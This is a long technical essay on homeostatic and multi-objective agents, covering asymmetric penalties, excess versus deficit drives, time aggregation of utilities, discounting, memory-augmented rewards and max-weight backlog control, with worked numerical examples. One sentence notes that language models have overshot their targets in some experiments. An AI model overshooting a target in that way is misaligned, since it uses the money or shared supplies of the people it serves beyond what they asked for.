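If an agent can't control a level exactly, an asymmetric penalty changes the level it should aim for. Suppose an animal chooses how much to eat, but its food level misses its aim by a normally distributed random amount with standard deviation s. With a symmetric penalty, such as the squared distance from the setpoint, the animal should aim at the setpoint however large s is.

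Now let each unit of shortfall cost 9 points and each unit of excess 1. Raising the aim slightly saves 9 points per unit whenever the animal would have ended up short, and costs 1 point per unit whenever it would have ended up over. It should therefore keep raising its aim until

9 × (chance of a shortfall) = 1 × (chance of an excess),

which happens when the chance of a shortfall is 10%. For a normal distribution, this means aiming 1.28s above the setpoint. In general, the chance of a shortfall should be h/(h + k).

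With the same 9-to-1 ratio, quadratic coefficients give a smaller margin, about 0.86s. A band with no penalty also reduces the margin. If s is 1 and the band covers values within 2 units of the setpoint, the two-slope margin falls from 1.28 to about 0.46, because most of the noise stays inside the band.

Under LINEX, an aim of m above the setpoint has an expected penalty of

e^(−cm + c²s²/2) + cm − 1.

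The expected LINEX loss is smallest when the exponent is zero, so the best margin is m = cs²/2. Doubling the noise s quadruples this margin, but only doubles the margin under a loss with two slopes. For s = 1, 2 and 4, the best margins are 0.5, 2 and 8 under LINEX with c = 1, and 1.28, 2.56 and 5.13 under a two-slope loss with a 9-to-1 ratio.

Christoffersen and Diebold derive both margins for forecasts, where guessing too low and guessing too high can carry different penalties. They also show that the margin should change whenever the noise does. In calm periods, a fixed margin based on average noise can be worse than no margin. Suppose that on a day when s is 0.5, the animal keeps the two-slope margin of 2.56, which suits s = 2. Its expected penalty is 2.56, compared with 1.99 if it aimed at the setpoint and 0.88 with the right margin of 0.64.

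Diabetes treatment involves the same problem. Kovatchev explains that doctors can safely lower a patient's average glucose only if they also reduce its swings, because otherwise it will at times fall dangerously low.

The size of the margin depends on the ratio of the two costs, which can be hard to estimate. *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment* (Cressie, 2022) considers predicting how high a flooding river will crest, where predicting too low does far more harm than predicting too high. After floods in eastern Australia in 2022, the head of the country's insurance council said that 3% of the money spent on such disasters goes to prevention and planning, and 97% to cleaning up. Cressie takes 97 to 3 as the cost ratio, which puts the prediction 1.88s above the average forecast. LINEX gives the same margin if c is 3.76/s. The calculation is rough, because the split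 in spending between prevention and cleanup doesn't measure how much damage one more metre of underprediction would do.

If only deficits are penalised, an agent always gains a little by storing more, however large its margin already is. When s is 1, the expected shortfall is 0.083 units with a margin of 1, 0.0085 with a margin of 2 and 0.0004 with a margin of 3. It keeps shrinking as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

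### How excess in one need affects the others

When nothing is uncertain, an agent with deficit-only drives gains nothing more once every need reaches its setpoint. It is then indifferent to taking more, and has no reason to return to the setpoint if it is far above it. A small additional reward is enough to make it hoard. For example, the bonus for tasty food that made an animal overeat by 1 unit under summed squares makes it eat without limit if excess is not penalised.

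Penalising excess creates a different problem when the only way to meet one need pushes another above its setpoint. Suppose an animal's only food is salty, and each portion adds 1 unit of food and 1 unit of salt. Every day the animal uses up 2 units of food and gets rid of 1 unit of salt. Both levels start at their setpoints, and the animal dies if either gets 10 units above or below its setpoint. If it eats 2 portions a day, its salt rises by 1 unit a day. If it eats 1, its food falls by 1 unit a day.

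| Penalty | Portions a day | Daily growth in food shortfall | Daily growth in salt excess | Days until death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deficits only | 2 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Squares, with deficits weighted 9 times as heavily | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 11 |
| Squares, with both sides weighted equally | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Absolute deviations, with salt weighted 1.1 and food 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

In the last row, each portion beyond the first removes 1 point of penalty for hunger but adds 1.1 for salt, so the animal refuses the extra food and starves with its salt exactly at the setpoint. In the first row, it ignores the salt and dies of the excess. Equal squares do best because hunger and excess salt become fatal at the same distance from their setpoints. If the animal could survive 90 units of excess salt, it would still starve after 20 days under equal squares but would live for 100 days with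 deficits weighted 9 times as heavily.

Having too much of something can be as fatal as running out of it. In Laurencon and colleagues' model, the agent can die if a level becomes too high or too low. A rule that only stops levels from falling too low does not protect against excess.

The weight given to deficits relative to excesses also determines which need counts as the worst under minimax. Suppose an animal is 4 units short of food and has 6 units too much salt, and each portion of food adds one unit of both. If deficits and excesses count equally, salt is the worst need, and the animal refuses a portion because it would raise the largest deviation from 6 to 7. If deficits count double, food scores 8 and salt 6, so food is the worst need. The animal eats one portion, which changes the scores to 6 and 7, but refuses a second, which would change them to 4 and 8 and so raise the largest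 score again.

The minimax guarantee also becomes lopsided. If deficits count 9 times as much and some option keeps every score within 9, the chosen option leaves no need more than 1 unit short, but it may leave one as much as 9 units over. A designer who knows the fatal limits can divide each deviation by the distance from the setpoint to the limit on that side. If food runs out 10 units below the setpoint and becomes dangerous 40 units above it, a unit of shortfall should count 4 times as much as a unit of excess.

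### Should an agent actively avoid excess?

Pihlakas argues that an agent should be penalised for having too much of something, not just stop earning rewards once it has enough. One reason is that excess can harm the need it was meant to serve, as overeating does. Another is that the penalty may limit side effects that the designer never thought to measure. Pihlakas applies this to needs with a natural limit. Resources that an agent can usefully collect in advance get diminishing returns instead, so more is always slightly better.

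Ávila Pires and colleagues observe that an animal that has eaten its fill wouldn't deliberately make itself hungry again, so they offer a deficit-only drive as an alternative to the symmetric one.

A symmetric drive can produce odd behaviour. Suppose an animal has 5 units too much food and 4 too little water. Under summed squares, getting rid of a unit of food reduces the penalty by 9 (25 − 16), while drinking a unit of water reduces it by only 7 (16 − 9). If both take the same effort, the animal burns off food before it drinks. Weighting deficits 9 times as heavily fixes this, because drinking then reduces the penalty by 63. A symmetric drive also makes it more dangerous to set the setpoint too low. If the designer sets it at 6 when the animal really needs 10, an animal at 10 will try to lose 4 units, but with a deficit-only drive it won't.

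The disagreement is partly about what a target means. Ávila Pires and colleagues describe a task in which an agent has to collect a given number of apples. For a target of three, its total starts at −3 and rises by 1 with each apple. If the penalty is the absolute value of the total, the agent does best by collecting exactly three. If only a negative total is penalised, three is a minimum, and collecting forty is just as good. "Exactly three" is usually the safer reading for an assistant that spends someone else's money or uses shared supplies. Language models have overshot their targets in some experiments.

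A penalty on excess can be lighter than the penalty on shortfall and still limit excess. With linear penalties, even if a unit of excess is penalised only a thousandth as much as a unit of shortfall, the best safety margin is 3.09s, whereas a deficit-only drive would have no limit. But a slope that shallow doesn't protect against other rewards, because any bonus per unit larger than the slope makes the agent hoard. A squared penalty on excess always stops the hoarding eventually, because each further unit adds a larger penalty than the last. With a bonus of 2 points per unit, the agent stops 100 units above the setpoint if the coefficient on squared excess is 0.01, and 10 units above if it is 0.1.

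## Should drives be balanced at every moment or over a longer period?

A penalty or utility scores an agent's needs at one moment. To score a whole life, a designer also has to combine the moments, and the result can depend on whether they combine the needs or the moments first. Suppose an animal can gather a total of 10 units of food and water a day. It could gather 5 units of each every day, alternate between a day of only food and a day of only water, or gather only food for the first half of its life and only water for the second.

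| Way of living | Average over time, then take the worse need | Take the worse need each day, then average | Lowest average of either need over any two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) every day | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (10, 0) and (0, 10) in turn | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| (10, 0) for half a life, then (0, 10) | 5 | 0 | 0 |

If the rule first averages each need over time, all three lives score equally well. If it first takes the worse need at each moment, a day without water scores as badly as half a life without it. Only the two-day average distinguishes the last two lives.

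The order matters because averaging and taking a minimum are different operations. Two sums can go in either order, and so can two minimums.

*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with vaccines. One plan sends 20,000 doses a month to country A for two months, then the same to country B. Another sends 10,000 a month to each for four months. Both countries end up with 40,000 doses either way, but under the first plan B waits two months for any. This delay shows up in the monthly totals but not in the final ones.

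If the parties are combined first at each check, the resulting score doesn't show who was behind, so an advantage at one time can't make up for a disadvantage at another. As an alternative, Alamdari and colleagues add up how far each party's running total is above or below the average at each check. Under the first plan, B is behind by 10,000, 20,000, 10,000 and 0 doses, a total of 40,000. If the four shipments went to A, B, B and A, the sum would be zero for both countries, although B would be behind at the first check and A at the third.

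### Where to apply the utility

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the same choice is when to apply a utility function to the rewards. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) distinguish three criteria in *It's a matter of timescale*. An episode is one complete run, such as a life or a month's work.

- Returns of scalarised rewards (RSR): apply the utility at every step, then add up the results.
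- Expected scalarised returns (ESR): add up each need's rewards over an episode, apply the utility to those totals, then average over episodes.
- Scalarised expected returns (SER): average each need's total over all possible episodes, then apply the utility once.

With a weighted sum, all three favour the same policy. With other utilities, SER can favour a policy that leaves one need unmet in half of all episodes and the other need unmet in the rest. Suppose a coin toss at birth decides whether an animal gets 10 units of food and no water, or 10 units of water and no food. If the utility is food times water, SER multiplies the average amounts and gives this policy 5 × 5 = 25 points, compared with 16 for a policy that always provides 4 units of each. But every life under the coin toss scores 0, so ESR ranks the second policy higher.

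*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) has a similar case, in which the best policy under SER has zero utility in every episode. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* that for a concave utility, a policy's SER score is never lower than its ESR score. A good SER score therefore doesn't guarantee good utility in any single life.

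SER makes sense when good and bad episodes average out, as for a company that processes thousands of videos a day and cares about its average power use and speed. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) notes that an agent can then switch policies between episodes. Averaging doesn't work for an animal that dies of thirst in one episode, because it has no later episodes to make up for it.

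Mertens and colleagues argue that all three criteria can matter in the same problem. A toxic substance can harm a worker through one large dose, a high total over a month or a high average over years. In their simulation, three workers share three tasks for 30 days, with limits of about 25 units of exposure a day and 400 a month. On the most toxic task, the most skilled worker absorbs an average of 17.5 units a day and the least skilled 56.

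The RSR agent, which was trained on daily doses, tended to leave each worker on the task that suited their skill. This kept average daily doses below 25 but gave the most skilled worker about 525 units a month. The ESR agent rotated the workers so that all three ended the month near 400, though some of them sometimes exceeded the daily limit. The SER agent protected two workers and sacrificed the least skilled. An agent trained on the product of all three scores gave that worker the most toxic task even more often.

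The sacrifice seems to come mainly from the utility's harm curve, which flattens at high doses. Once a worker is far over the limit, more exposure barely lowers the score, as with a capped penalty. Even a perfect rotation leaves each worker with about 406 units a month and scores at most about 1.4 points out of 3. Always giving the least skilled worker the most toxic task scores about 1.9 under both ESR and SER. The ESR agent's even rotation was therefore not the best policy under ESR, and applying this utility to each month separately wouldn't reliably protect the third worker.

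### The cost of constant balance

In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas warns that an agent could balance its needs too often. If it tried to keep food and drink equal at every moment, it would run back and forth between them and collect too little of both.

Peng and colleagues describe a taxi that serves two neighbourhoods. Each ride takes one unit of time, and so does driving between the neighbourhoods. In 11 units of time, a taxi that changes neighbourhood after every ride completes 3 rides in each, while one that changes only once completes 5 in each.

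Constant balance can be wasteful even when switching takes no time or effort, because it stops an agent from concentrating on whichever resource is plentiful that day. Suppose an animal can gather either 10 units of food or 2 of water on odd days, and the reverse on even days. If it divides each day to get equal amounts, it averages about 1.7 units of each a day. If it gathers only food on odd days and only water on even days, it averages 5. *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation* (Si Salem, Iosifidis and Neglia, 2022) similarly argues that sharing resources fairly over a long period reduces total welfare less than sharing them fairly in every time slot.

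*Fairness over time in dynamic resource allocation with an application in Healthcare* (2021) shows that keeping running totals as equal as possible at each step can prevent balance in the long run. Suppose an agent with two drives can satisfy them by (5, 4), (10, 0) or (0, 10) on each of two days. The most balanced choice on the first day is (5, 4), and choosing it again keeps the totals closest on the second, so the agent ends with (10, 8). Choosing (10, 0) and then (0, 10) would have given it (10, 10).

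Walking between sources makes the problem worse. Suppose food and water are 10 minutes apart, both levels fall by 0.2 units a minute, and each minute at a source adds 1 unit. An animal that starts equally short of both and always serves the worse need eats for about a minute, until water becomes the worse need, then walks 10 minutes to drink. The table shows what happens if the animal stays longer at each source. In the last three rows, it keeps both levels steady over time and spends 40% of its time eating and drinking.

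| Minutes per visit | Time spent walking | Time left for other activities | Fall in each need between visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | none, and both levels keep declining | 4.2 |
| 6.7 | 60% | none | 5.3 |
| 10 | 40% | 20% | 8 |
| 20 | 20% | 40% | 16 |

Longer visits free up time but require larger stores. With stores of 10 units, the animal can stay for at most 12.5 minutes, which leaves 28% of its time for other activities.

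The agent walks constantly because it looks only one step ahead. If it planned its whole route to minimise the sum of squared deviations over time, it would account for the walk, because both needs get worse on the way.

### Staying with one need

A simple agent can avoid the walking by switching only when the other need is worse by some margin. In the example, the gap between the two needs changes by 1 unit for each minute at a source. With a margin of 5 units, the animal arrives at the food when food is 5 units worse than water and leaves when water is 5 units worse than food, so each visit lasts 10 minutes. The animal needs a margin of at least 3.3 units to keep up.

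Queueing theory has the same problem and the same remedy. The max-weight policy is guaranteed to keep every queue under control whenever this is possible, but only if switching takes no time. When switching does take time, Hsieh, Hou and Liu explain in *Delay-Optimal Scheduling for Queueing Systems with Switching Overhead* (2017), the policy can waste much of its time on it, like a traffic light that changes too often and loses several seconds each time while the junction clears. They prove that the guarantee returns if the server switches only when the new choice is better by a large enough margin. In *Heavy Traffic Queue Length Behavior in Switches with Reconfiguration Delay* (2017), the required margin depends on the urgency of the most urgent choice.

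*Dynamic Server Allocation Under Stochastic Switchover on Time-Varying Links* (Mohammadalizadeh and Karl, 2026) describes a system that points a laser link at one drone at a time and plans how long each visit will last. Aiming the link at another drone takes time, so before switching, the system multiplies the expected benefit by the share of time it would spend on service rather than aiming. A 10-minute visit after a 10-minute switch therefore counts half as much as one that needs no switch. The system can end a visit early if the drone's queue empties, the link fails or another queue becomes much more urgent.

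Rohlfshagen and Bryson (2010), in *Flexible latching*, tested persistence in simulated animals that had to eat and drink to survive and could groom each other or explore in their spare time. An animal started eating or drinking when that need fell below 200 units. Without persistence, it stopped as soon as the need was back at 200. Over 5,000 steps, animals without persistence performed an average of 886 useful actions, not counting travel, and never groomed or explored.

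Animals that continued to 210 units still had no spare time. Continuing to 300 raised the number of useful actions to 3,498, of which 2,037 were exploration. The extra 100 units lasted 1,000 steps, which gave the animals time for other activities.

Persistence can also go wrong when something interrupts the animal. If it has almost finished eating when the food runs out, it may walk a long way for the last few units. With five interruptions per visit, animals that always continued to 300 units managed 1,028 useful actions, compared with 2,666 for animals that reconsidered their priorities after each interruption.

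In a harsher version, where the animals started eating and drinking at 40 units, reconsidering also greatly reduced deaths with two or three interruptions. Letting a critically low need interrupt the other reduced deaths further in those cases, but slightly increased them with only one interruption.

### How discounting hides late neglect

The discount factor γ also affects how an agent balances its needs over time, because it gives later steps less weight. The steps after the first m together carry a fraction γ^m of the total weight. At γ = 0.99, the steps after the first 100 carry 37% of the weight, and those after the first 458 carry 1%.

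Suppose an agent provides 5 units each of food and water for 458 steps, then 10 units of food and no water forever. Its discounted averages are 5.05 for food and 4.95 for water. Water, the worse-served need, therefore scores only 1% less than it would under perfect balance, even though the agent never provides it again after step 458.

Discounting can also make an agent accept a permanent loss for a small early gain. Suppose drawing heavily on a well lowers the penalty by 1 point on each of the first 458 steps, but raises it by 98 points on every step after that. The agent draws on the well, even though the later increase is almost as large as the penalty for an empty 10-unit store under summed squares.

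The choice matters most when the agent can't undo the damage. An agent that adds up penalties step by step gives a future deficit more weight as it gets closer, so it will act in time if a late remedy is available. An agent that applies its utility to discounted totals lacks this safeguard, because its balanced early years still dominate the totals.

How far ahead an agent looks also depends on the length of a step. If a step is a minute, 458 steps last less than 8 hours, but if it is a day, they last 15 months. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) discounts past events and suggests choosing the discount factor by its half-life, the number of steps after which the weight halves. The same calculation works for future events. The half-life is 69 steps at γ = 0.99, and a half-life of 10,000 steps requires γ ≈ 0.99993.

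In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) stress that the discount factor is the designer's choice, not a fact about the environment. They suggest training policies for several discount factors at once, so the user can compare the resulting behaviour before choosing.

A designer can avoid discounting by using the average reward over an infinite future,

lim (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N)/N as N → ∞,

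where r is the reward at each step. But this average ignores any finite period of deprivation. A thousand years without water followed by perfect balance forever scores the same as perfect balance from the start.

A long-run average can even fail to reflect deprivation that never stops recurring. Suppose an agent provides 10 units a day, all food on the first day and all water on the next, then two days of each, three days of each, and so on. Both needs average 5 units a day in the long run, but the spells without food or water grow longer without limit.

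### How long each need can wait

A time window avoids both problems, since it can require that an agent get enough food and water every week. Altman, Avrachenkov and Ramanath (2011), in *Multiscale Fairness and Its Application to Resource Allocation in Wireless Networks*, point out that different uses of a network may require averaging over different periods. Needs may too. If a full water store lasts 3 days and a full food store lasts 20, a weekly average is short enough for food but too long for water.

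The window should also move with time. With fixed calendar weeks, an animal could drink on the Monday of one week and the Sunday of the next, which satisfies a requirement to drink every week but leaves it without water for 12 days. Requiring a drink in every period of seven consecutive days rules this out.

Drives can be balanced on average over a period and still be badly out of balance at some moments. *SCALES* (2022) compares limiting the disparity between parties at every step with limiting its average over a whole run. When the limit applied to the average, the disparity exceeded it at some steps.

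If an agent can store what it needs, the designer can often score the level of each store instead of the amount received each day, and then no time window is needed. Suppose an animal uses 5 units each of food and water a day and starts with both stores full at 10. If it takes 10 units of food one day and 10 units of water the next, and keeps alternating, neither store falls below 5. If it takes only food for half its life, its water runs out after two days. The levels already reflect past deliveries, so the agent can balance them at every moment without having to take in both food and water every day.

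Balancing over a longer period doesn't work for needs that an agent can't store. If the animal couldn't store water, alternating would leave it thirsty every other day. Pihlakas's example is the human need for novelty, which may be satisfied one day but returns the next. A week's worth of new experiences on Monday doesn't satisfy the need for the rest of the week, so each day needs its own target.

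Some harms have to be assessed over more than one time period. In radiation therapy, doctors have to limit the damage to surrounding organs in each session and make sure the total dose is enough to kill the tumour. Mertens and colleagues contrast this with car collisions, where the risk of injury depends on the force of each impact and many gentle bumps don't add up to a severe crash.

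## What must an agent remember to prevent long-run neglect?

To balance its needs over time, an agent has to know how much it has already obtained for each one. Suppose an animal's utility is its total food times its total water. One future would bring 1 unit of each, and another would bring 10 units of food and no water. If the animal starts from nothing, the first future is worth 1 and the second 0. But if it has already had 10 units of water and no food, the first would bring its totals to 1 food and 11 water, worth 11, and the second to 10 of each, worth 100. Peng and colleagues use these numbers to show that the best choice can depend on the past even when the agent's surroundings are the same.

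The reward functions of ordinary reinforcement learning are Markovian, meaning that they score each action from the current situation alone.

### What a reward without memory can express

Suppose each need has its own reward, and an aggregation rule ranks all policies by the expected returns they bring to the needs. Skalse and Abate ask when a single Markovian reward would produce the same ranking. Their theorem allows this only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum, which rules out most of the alternatives:

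- Minimax has an equivalent reward only if the same need does worst under every policy, so that the others never affect the ranking.
- Lexical priority has one only if the lower needs add nothing. This happens when each of them is the same under every policy, or ranks the policies exactly as the top need does or exactly in reverse.
- A rule that maximises one need once another has reached a threshold has an equivalent reward only in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold.

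With a Markovian reward, there is always an optimal policy that needs no memory, but a rule such as minimax may require the agent to track which need has received less.

The theorem concerns the whole ranking of policies. If a designer already knows the ideal behaviour and it needs no memory, they can always write a reward that ranks it first. Skalse and Abate consider the whole ranking more important because learning agents rarely find the best policy. Suppose three policies bring food and water in the amounts (6, 6), (4, 4) and (10, 0). Minimax and an equally weighted sum both put (6, 6) first, but the sum ranks (10, 0) above (4, 4). An agent that uses the sum and never discovers (6, 6) would therefore learn to neglect water.

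A second theorem covers a single need. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markovian reward has a return equal to the logarithm, the exponential or a quadratic function of another reward's return in every possible life. The proof considers all sequences of situations and actions. An exception is an environment shaped like a tree, where only one path leads to each situation, so the situation already records the agent's past.

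### Putting the past into the state

The remedy this exception suggests is to include a running total for each need in the agent's situation. A reward that depends only on the situation can then still take the past into account. Homeostatic agents already do this by sensing their own levels.

Ávila Pires and colleagues call the running total a stock. If c is the current stock, r the next reward and γ the discount factor, the new stock is

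(c + r)/γ.

Later rewards count for less, so the agent needs more of them to make up the same shortfall. Dividing by γ accounts for this. With γ = 0.9, a shortfall of 9 units becomes 10 after one step without reward. Without discounting, the stock is an ordinary total.

Let f be the utility of a stock. Without discounting, the agent can receive f(new stock) − f(old stock) as its reward at each step. If f is minus the sum of squares, this reward is the fall in the total penalty, which is the reward Keramati and Gutkin gave their homeostatic agents. With discounting, the method also requires that multiplying every stock by γ leave the ranking of gambles unchanged. Squares meet this condition because this shrinks every penalty by the same factor, γ².

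The starting stock can also serve as an instruction. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained one agent on the video game Pong and had it reach different requested scores by changing only its starting stock. Without the stock, they would probably have needed a separate reward function for each score.

Adding totals to the state isn't enough for every rule. Minimax applied to each need's average over all possible lives depends on lives the agent isn't living, which a record of its own past can't include, so Skalse and Abate's theorem still applies. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that their conversion into a reward works only for objectives that average a utility over possible lives. It fails for a rule that treats any chance of a negative total as equally unacceptable, but a planner that tracks the whole distribution of outcomes can still follow that rule in undiscounted tasks of fixed length.

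Memory also makes planning harder. Peng and colleagues show that with a nonlinear utility, the best action depends on the situation, the totals so far and the number of steps left. A taxi that has served only one neighbourhood should drive to the other if it has time to get there and complete a ride, but gains nothing by leaving with one step left. With three needs and 100 possible totals for each, every situation has a million possible combinations of totals. Peng and colleagues reduce this number by rounding the totals, and prove that the result stays close to the best if the utility is smooth. Rounding is riskier with thresholds and lexical priority, where a tiny change in one total can reverse a choice.

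One kind of utility needs no totals. Ávila Pires and colleagues report a result by Marthe and colleagues that planning methods can optimise an exponential utility of a single total without remembering it, at least in undiscounted tasks of fixed length. This works because

e^(−(past + future)) = e^(−past) × e^(−future),

so the past multiplies the value of every option by the same number. With two needs, however, there are two such numbers, and they act as weights. If food has received more than water, MORE gives future water more weight than future food. The agent has to remember the difference, or it may keep serving food.

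### Drives with different discount rates

Memory can matter even for a weighted sum. Pitis gives the example of an agent that can either work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. If the agent adds the two discounted returns, its options score as follows:

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
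| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But the table is the same tomorrow, so the agent plays again and puts off work again. By always choosing the plan that looks best, it ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. The proof takes Harsanyi's assumptions and adds that the agent's plans for tomorrow must still look best when tomorrow comes. No Markovian way of combining the drives can satisfy all these conditions if the drives may have different discount factors.

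To fix this, the agent must store one extra number per drive, its current weight. After each step, the agent multiplies each weight by that drive's discount factor and divides it by a common discount factor. If the common factor is 0.9, the weight of work stays at 1, while the weight of play falls to 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 after the first day. Playing is worthwhile only if its weight is above 0.6, so the agent now works as planned.

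This makes the agent consistent but doesn't protect play. After 10 days, the weight of play is about 0.003, and the agent never plays again. Pitis objects to letting the first day's preferences decide everything that follows and proposes mixing some of the original weights back in at each step. In this example, if the mixture is small enough, the agent still plays for one day and then works forever. Play would return only if its urgency grew while it went unserved.

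### Backlog control

A backlog provides this growing urgency. It is a running total of how much service a need is owed, which rises with each new demand and falls with each service. If Q is a need's backlog, s the service it receives in a step and a the new demand, then

new Q = max(Q − s, 0) + a.

The agent tries to keep half the sum of squared backlogs small. (The half only makes the algebra tidier.) As long as s is no larger than Q, one step changes a need's share of this sum by

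½(Q + a − s)² − ½Q² = Q(a − s) + ½(a − s)².

The last term stays small if demands and services are limited, so the first one dominates when the backlog is large. The agent can't control the demand a, which leaves the term −Qs. It should therefore choose the action with the largest total of

backlog × service rate,

added up over the needs the action serves. This is the max-weight rule.

The animal in the earlier example can gather either 10 units of food or 2 of water on odd days, and either 2 of food or 10 of water on even days. Each day, it must choose one and needs 4 units of each. On the first morning, it is owed 4 units of food and 5 of water. The table compares backlog control with a rule that always serves the longest backlog. Each pair gives the food and water owed when the animal chooses.

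| Day | Yield of food, water | Owed under backlog control | Choice | Owed under longest backlog | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 2 | 4, 5 | food | 4, 5 | water |
| 2 | 2, 10 | 4, 9 | water | 8, 7 | food |
| 3 | 10, 2 | 8, 4 | food | 10, 11 | water |
| 4 | 2, 10 | 4, 8 | water | 14, 13 | food |
| 5 | 10, 2 | 8, 4 | food | 16, 17 | water |

On day 1, backlog control multiplies each backlog by that resource's yield, getting 4 × 10 = 40 for food and 5 × 2 = 10 for water, so it gathers food. From day 3, its backlogs repeat every two days. The longest-backlog rule ignores the yields and always picks whichever resource is scarce that day, so both backlogs grow without end, by an average of 3 units a day.

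This failure depends on the animal's starting backlogs. If it is owed 5 units of food and 4 of water on the first morning, the longest-backlog rule picks the plentiful resource every day and does just as well. A designer who tested the rule only from a start like this could miss the problem.

The longest-backlog rule is simpler and sometimes enough. *Resource Allocation and Cross-Layer Control in Wireless Networks* (Georgiadis, Neely and Tassiulas, 2006) points out that it is the same as max-weight when a single server serves one queue at a time and every available queue has the same service rate. *Stability of Multiclass Queueing Networks under Longest-Queue and Longest-Dominating-Queue Scheduling* (2012) proves that the longest-backlog rule also works in networks with two groups of two queues, but in general it needs extra conditions that max-weight doesn't.

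### The guarantee

Around 1990, the engineers Leandros Tassiulas and Anthony Ephremides proved that max-weight keeps every queue stable whenever some policy could do so with capacity to spare. Georgiadis and colleagues add an explicit limit. If some policy could serve every need at an average rate at least ε above its demand, then under backlog control the total backlog averages at most B/ε over the long run, where B is a constant that depends on the sizes of the demands and services.

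The proof compares backlog control with that other policy, which the agent never has to find:

1. In each step, half the sum of squares rises by at most B, minus the total of backlog × (service − demand).
2. The other policy would give every need at least ε more than its demand on average, so this total would be at least ε times the total backlog. Backlog control picks the largest total available, so it does at least as well.
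3. The sum of squares therefore tends to fall whenever the total backlog is above B/ε. Since the sum can't go below zero, the backlog can't stay above that level on average.

Suppose a coin toss each morning decides which resource yields 10 units and which yields 2. Always gathering the plentiful one would provide an average of 5 units of each per day. If the daily demand for each is 4, ε is 5 − 4 = 1. B is half the sum of the squares of the largest service and the two demands, or ½ × (100 + 16 + 16) = 66, so the total backlog averages at most B/ε = 66 units. If each demand rises to 4.9, ε falls to 0.1 and the limit rises to about 740. The actual backlog can be well below these limits. In the table, where good days alternate, it settles at 12.

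The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- There is some slack. If each demand were exactly 5 units a day, the animal would need 10 units in total and could never gather more than 10, so its total backlog could never fall. (When demands exceed capacity, no rule can keep every backlog bounded.)
- Demands and services have limited size, or at least limited variation. Otherwise, rare but enormous demands could make the average backlog infinite.
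- The agent knows its current backlogs and how much each action would serve each need today. It doesn't need to know the average demands or the odds of a good day.
- The randomness doesn't have an unlimited memory. If good and bad days come in long runs, the proof looks several steps ahead at a time, and the limit grows.
- The agent's choices don't change the demands, and serving one need doesn't create work for another.
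- Every need can wait. The backlog has no fatal level in this mathematics, so a limit of 66 units doesn't protect an animal that dies when it is owed 10.

*Learning and Information in Stochastic Networks and Queues* (Walton and Xu, 2021) considers an agent that has to learn how best to serve a single queue. It shows that jobs wait longer than under the best service by at most the time the agent has lost to poor choices since the queue was last empty. Mistakes made before then therefore no longer add to the wait.

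It is harder to drop the assumption that serving one need creates no work for the others. Walking to the river to drink, for example, makes an animal hungrier. *Stability and Instability of the MaxWeight Policy* (2019) shows that max-weight can fail when finished jobs move on to other queues, even if the servers have enough capacity. Backpressure, the version of max-weight for work that passes through several stages, restores the guarantee.

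Whether a backlog is "under control" also depends on the definition. Neely (2010), in *Stability and Capacity Regions for Discrete Time Queueing Networks*, compares four. One requires only that the backlog divided by the elapsed time shrink to zero, which allows a backlog of 100 after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million. A stricter one requires the average backlog to stay bounded. Neely proves that under mild conditions, agents can meet the same range of demands under all four definitions, apart from borderline cases. But a backlog that grows forever, even slowly, will eventually kill an animal with limited stores.

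### Remembering what a need is owed

A simpler memory would record only how much each need has received, and the agent would then serve whichever need has received least. This rule can leave a need permanently neglected, even though it sounds fair.

Georgiadis and colleagues test a rule of this kind on a transmitter with two queues. In an equivalent example with drives, an animal's food source is open in 50% of steps and its water source in 60%, independently of each other. An open source provides 1 unit, and the animal can use only one source per step. It needs an average of 0.25 units of food and 0.5 units of water per step. At least one source is open in 80% of steps, and the animal needs to gather in only 75%, so it should be able to keep up.

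Suppose the animal gives priority to the need that has received less so far, as long as that need has a backlog. Food has received less because the animal needs less of it, so food gets priority. Eating takes up 25% of steps. Water is available in 60% of the rest, so the animal can drink in 45% of all steps, but it needs to drink in 50%. The water backlog therefore grows by about 1 unit every 20 steps. Food never loses priority, because water has still received more.

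The rule based on past service wastes steps in which only the food source is open, because the animal has often already eaten when it could have drunk. Backlog control serves the open source with the larger backlog, so the animal drinks whenever it can if its water backlog is larger, and leaves eating for the steps when only food is available. In simulations with 100 levels of demand and 5 million steps at each, Georgiadis and colleagues found that max-weight kept up with every level within capacity, while the rule based on past service failed at some of them.

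### Demands that nobody can predict

The guarantee so far applies to random demands. Approachability, an idea from game theory, covers demands chosen by an adversary. The mathematician David Blackwell introduced it in 1956 for a game in which each round gives the player several scores at once, such as one for food and one for water. The player wants the average scores to approach a target set, whatever the opponent does.

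Blackwell proved that this is possible for a convex target set (one without dents or holes) exactly when, for every mixture of moves the opponent could use, the player has a mixture whose expected scores lie in the set. The condition concerns replies to a known mixture, but the player can succeed without knowing the opponent's mixture by remembering the average scores so far.

Suppose that each day the animal needs 1 unit of either food or water, and must decide which to gather before it learns which it needs. The target is an average shortfall of zero or less in both. If the animal knew that it would need food with probability q, it could gather food with probability q and break even on both, so Blackwell's condition holds.

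An animal that chooses what to gather with fixed probabilities can't keep up with every sequence of demands. If it tosses a fair coin and every demand is for food, it falls behind by an average of half a unit a day. If it remembers what it still needed from the day before, it can gather that, and its shortfall will never exceed 1 unit.

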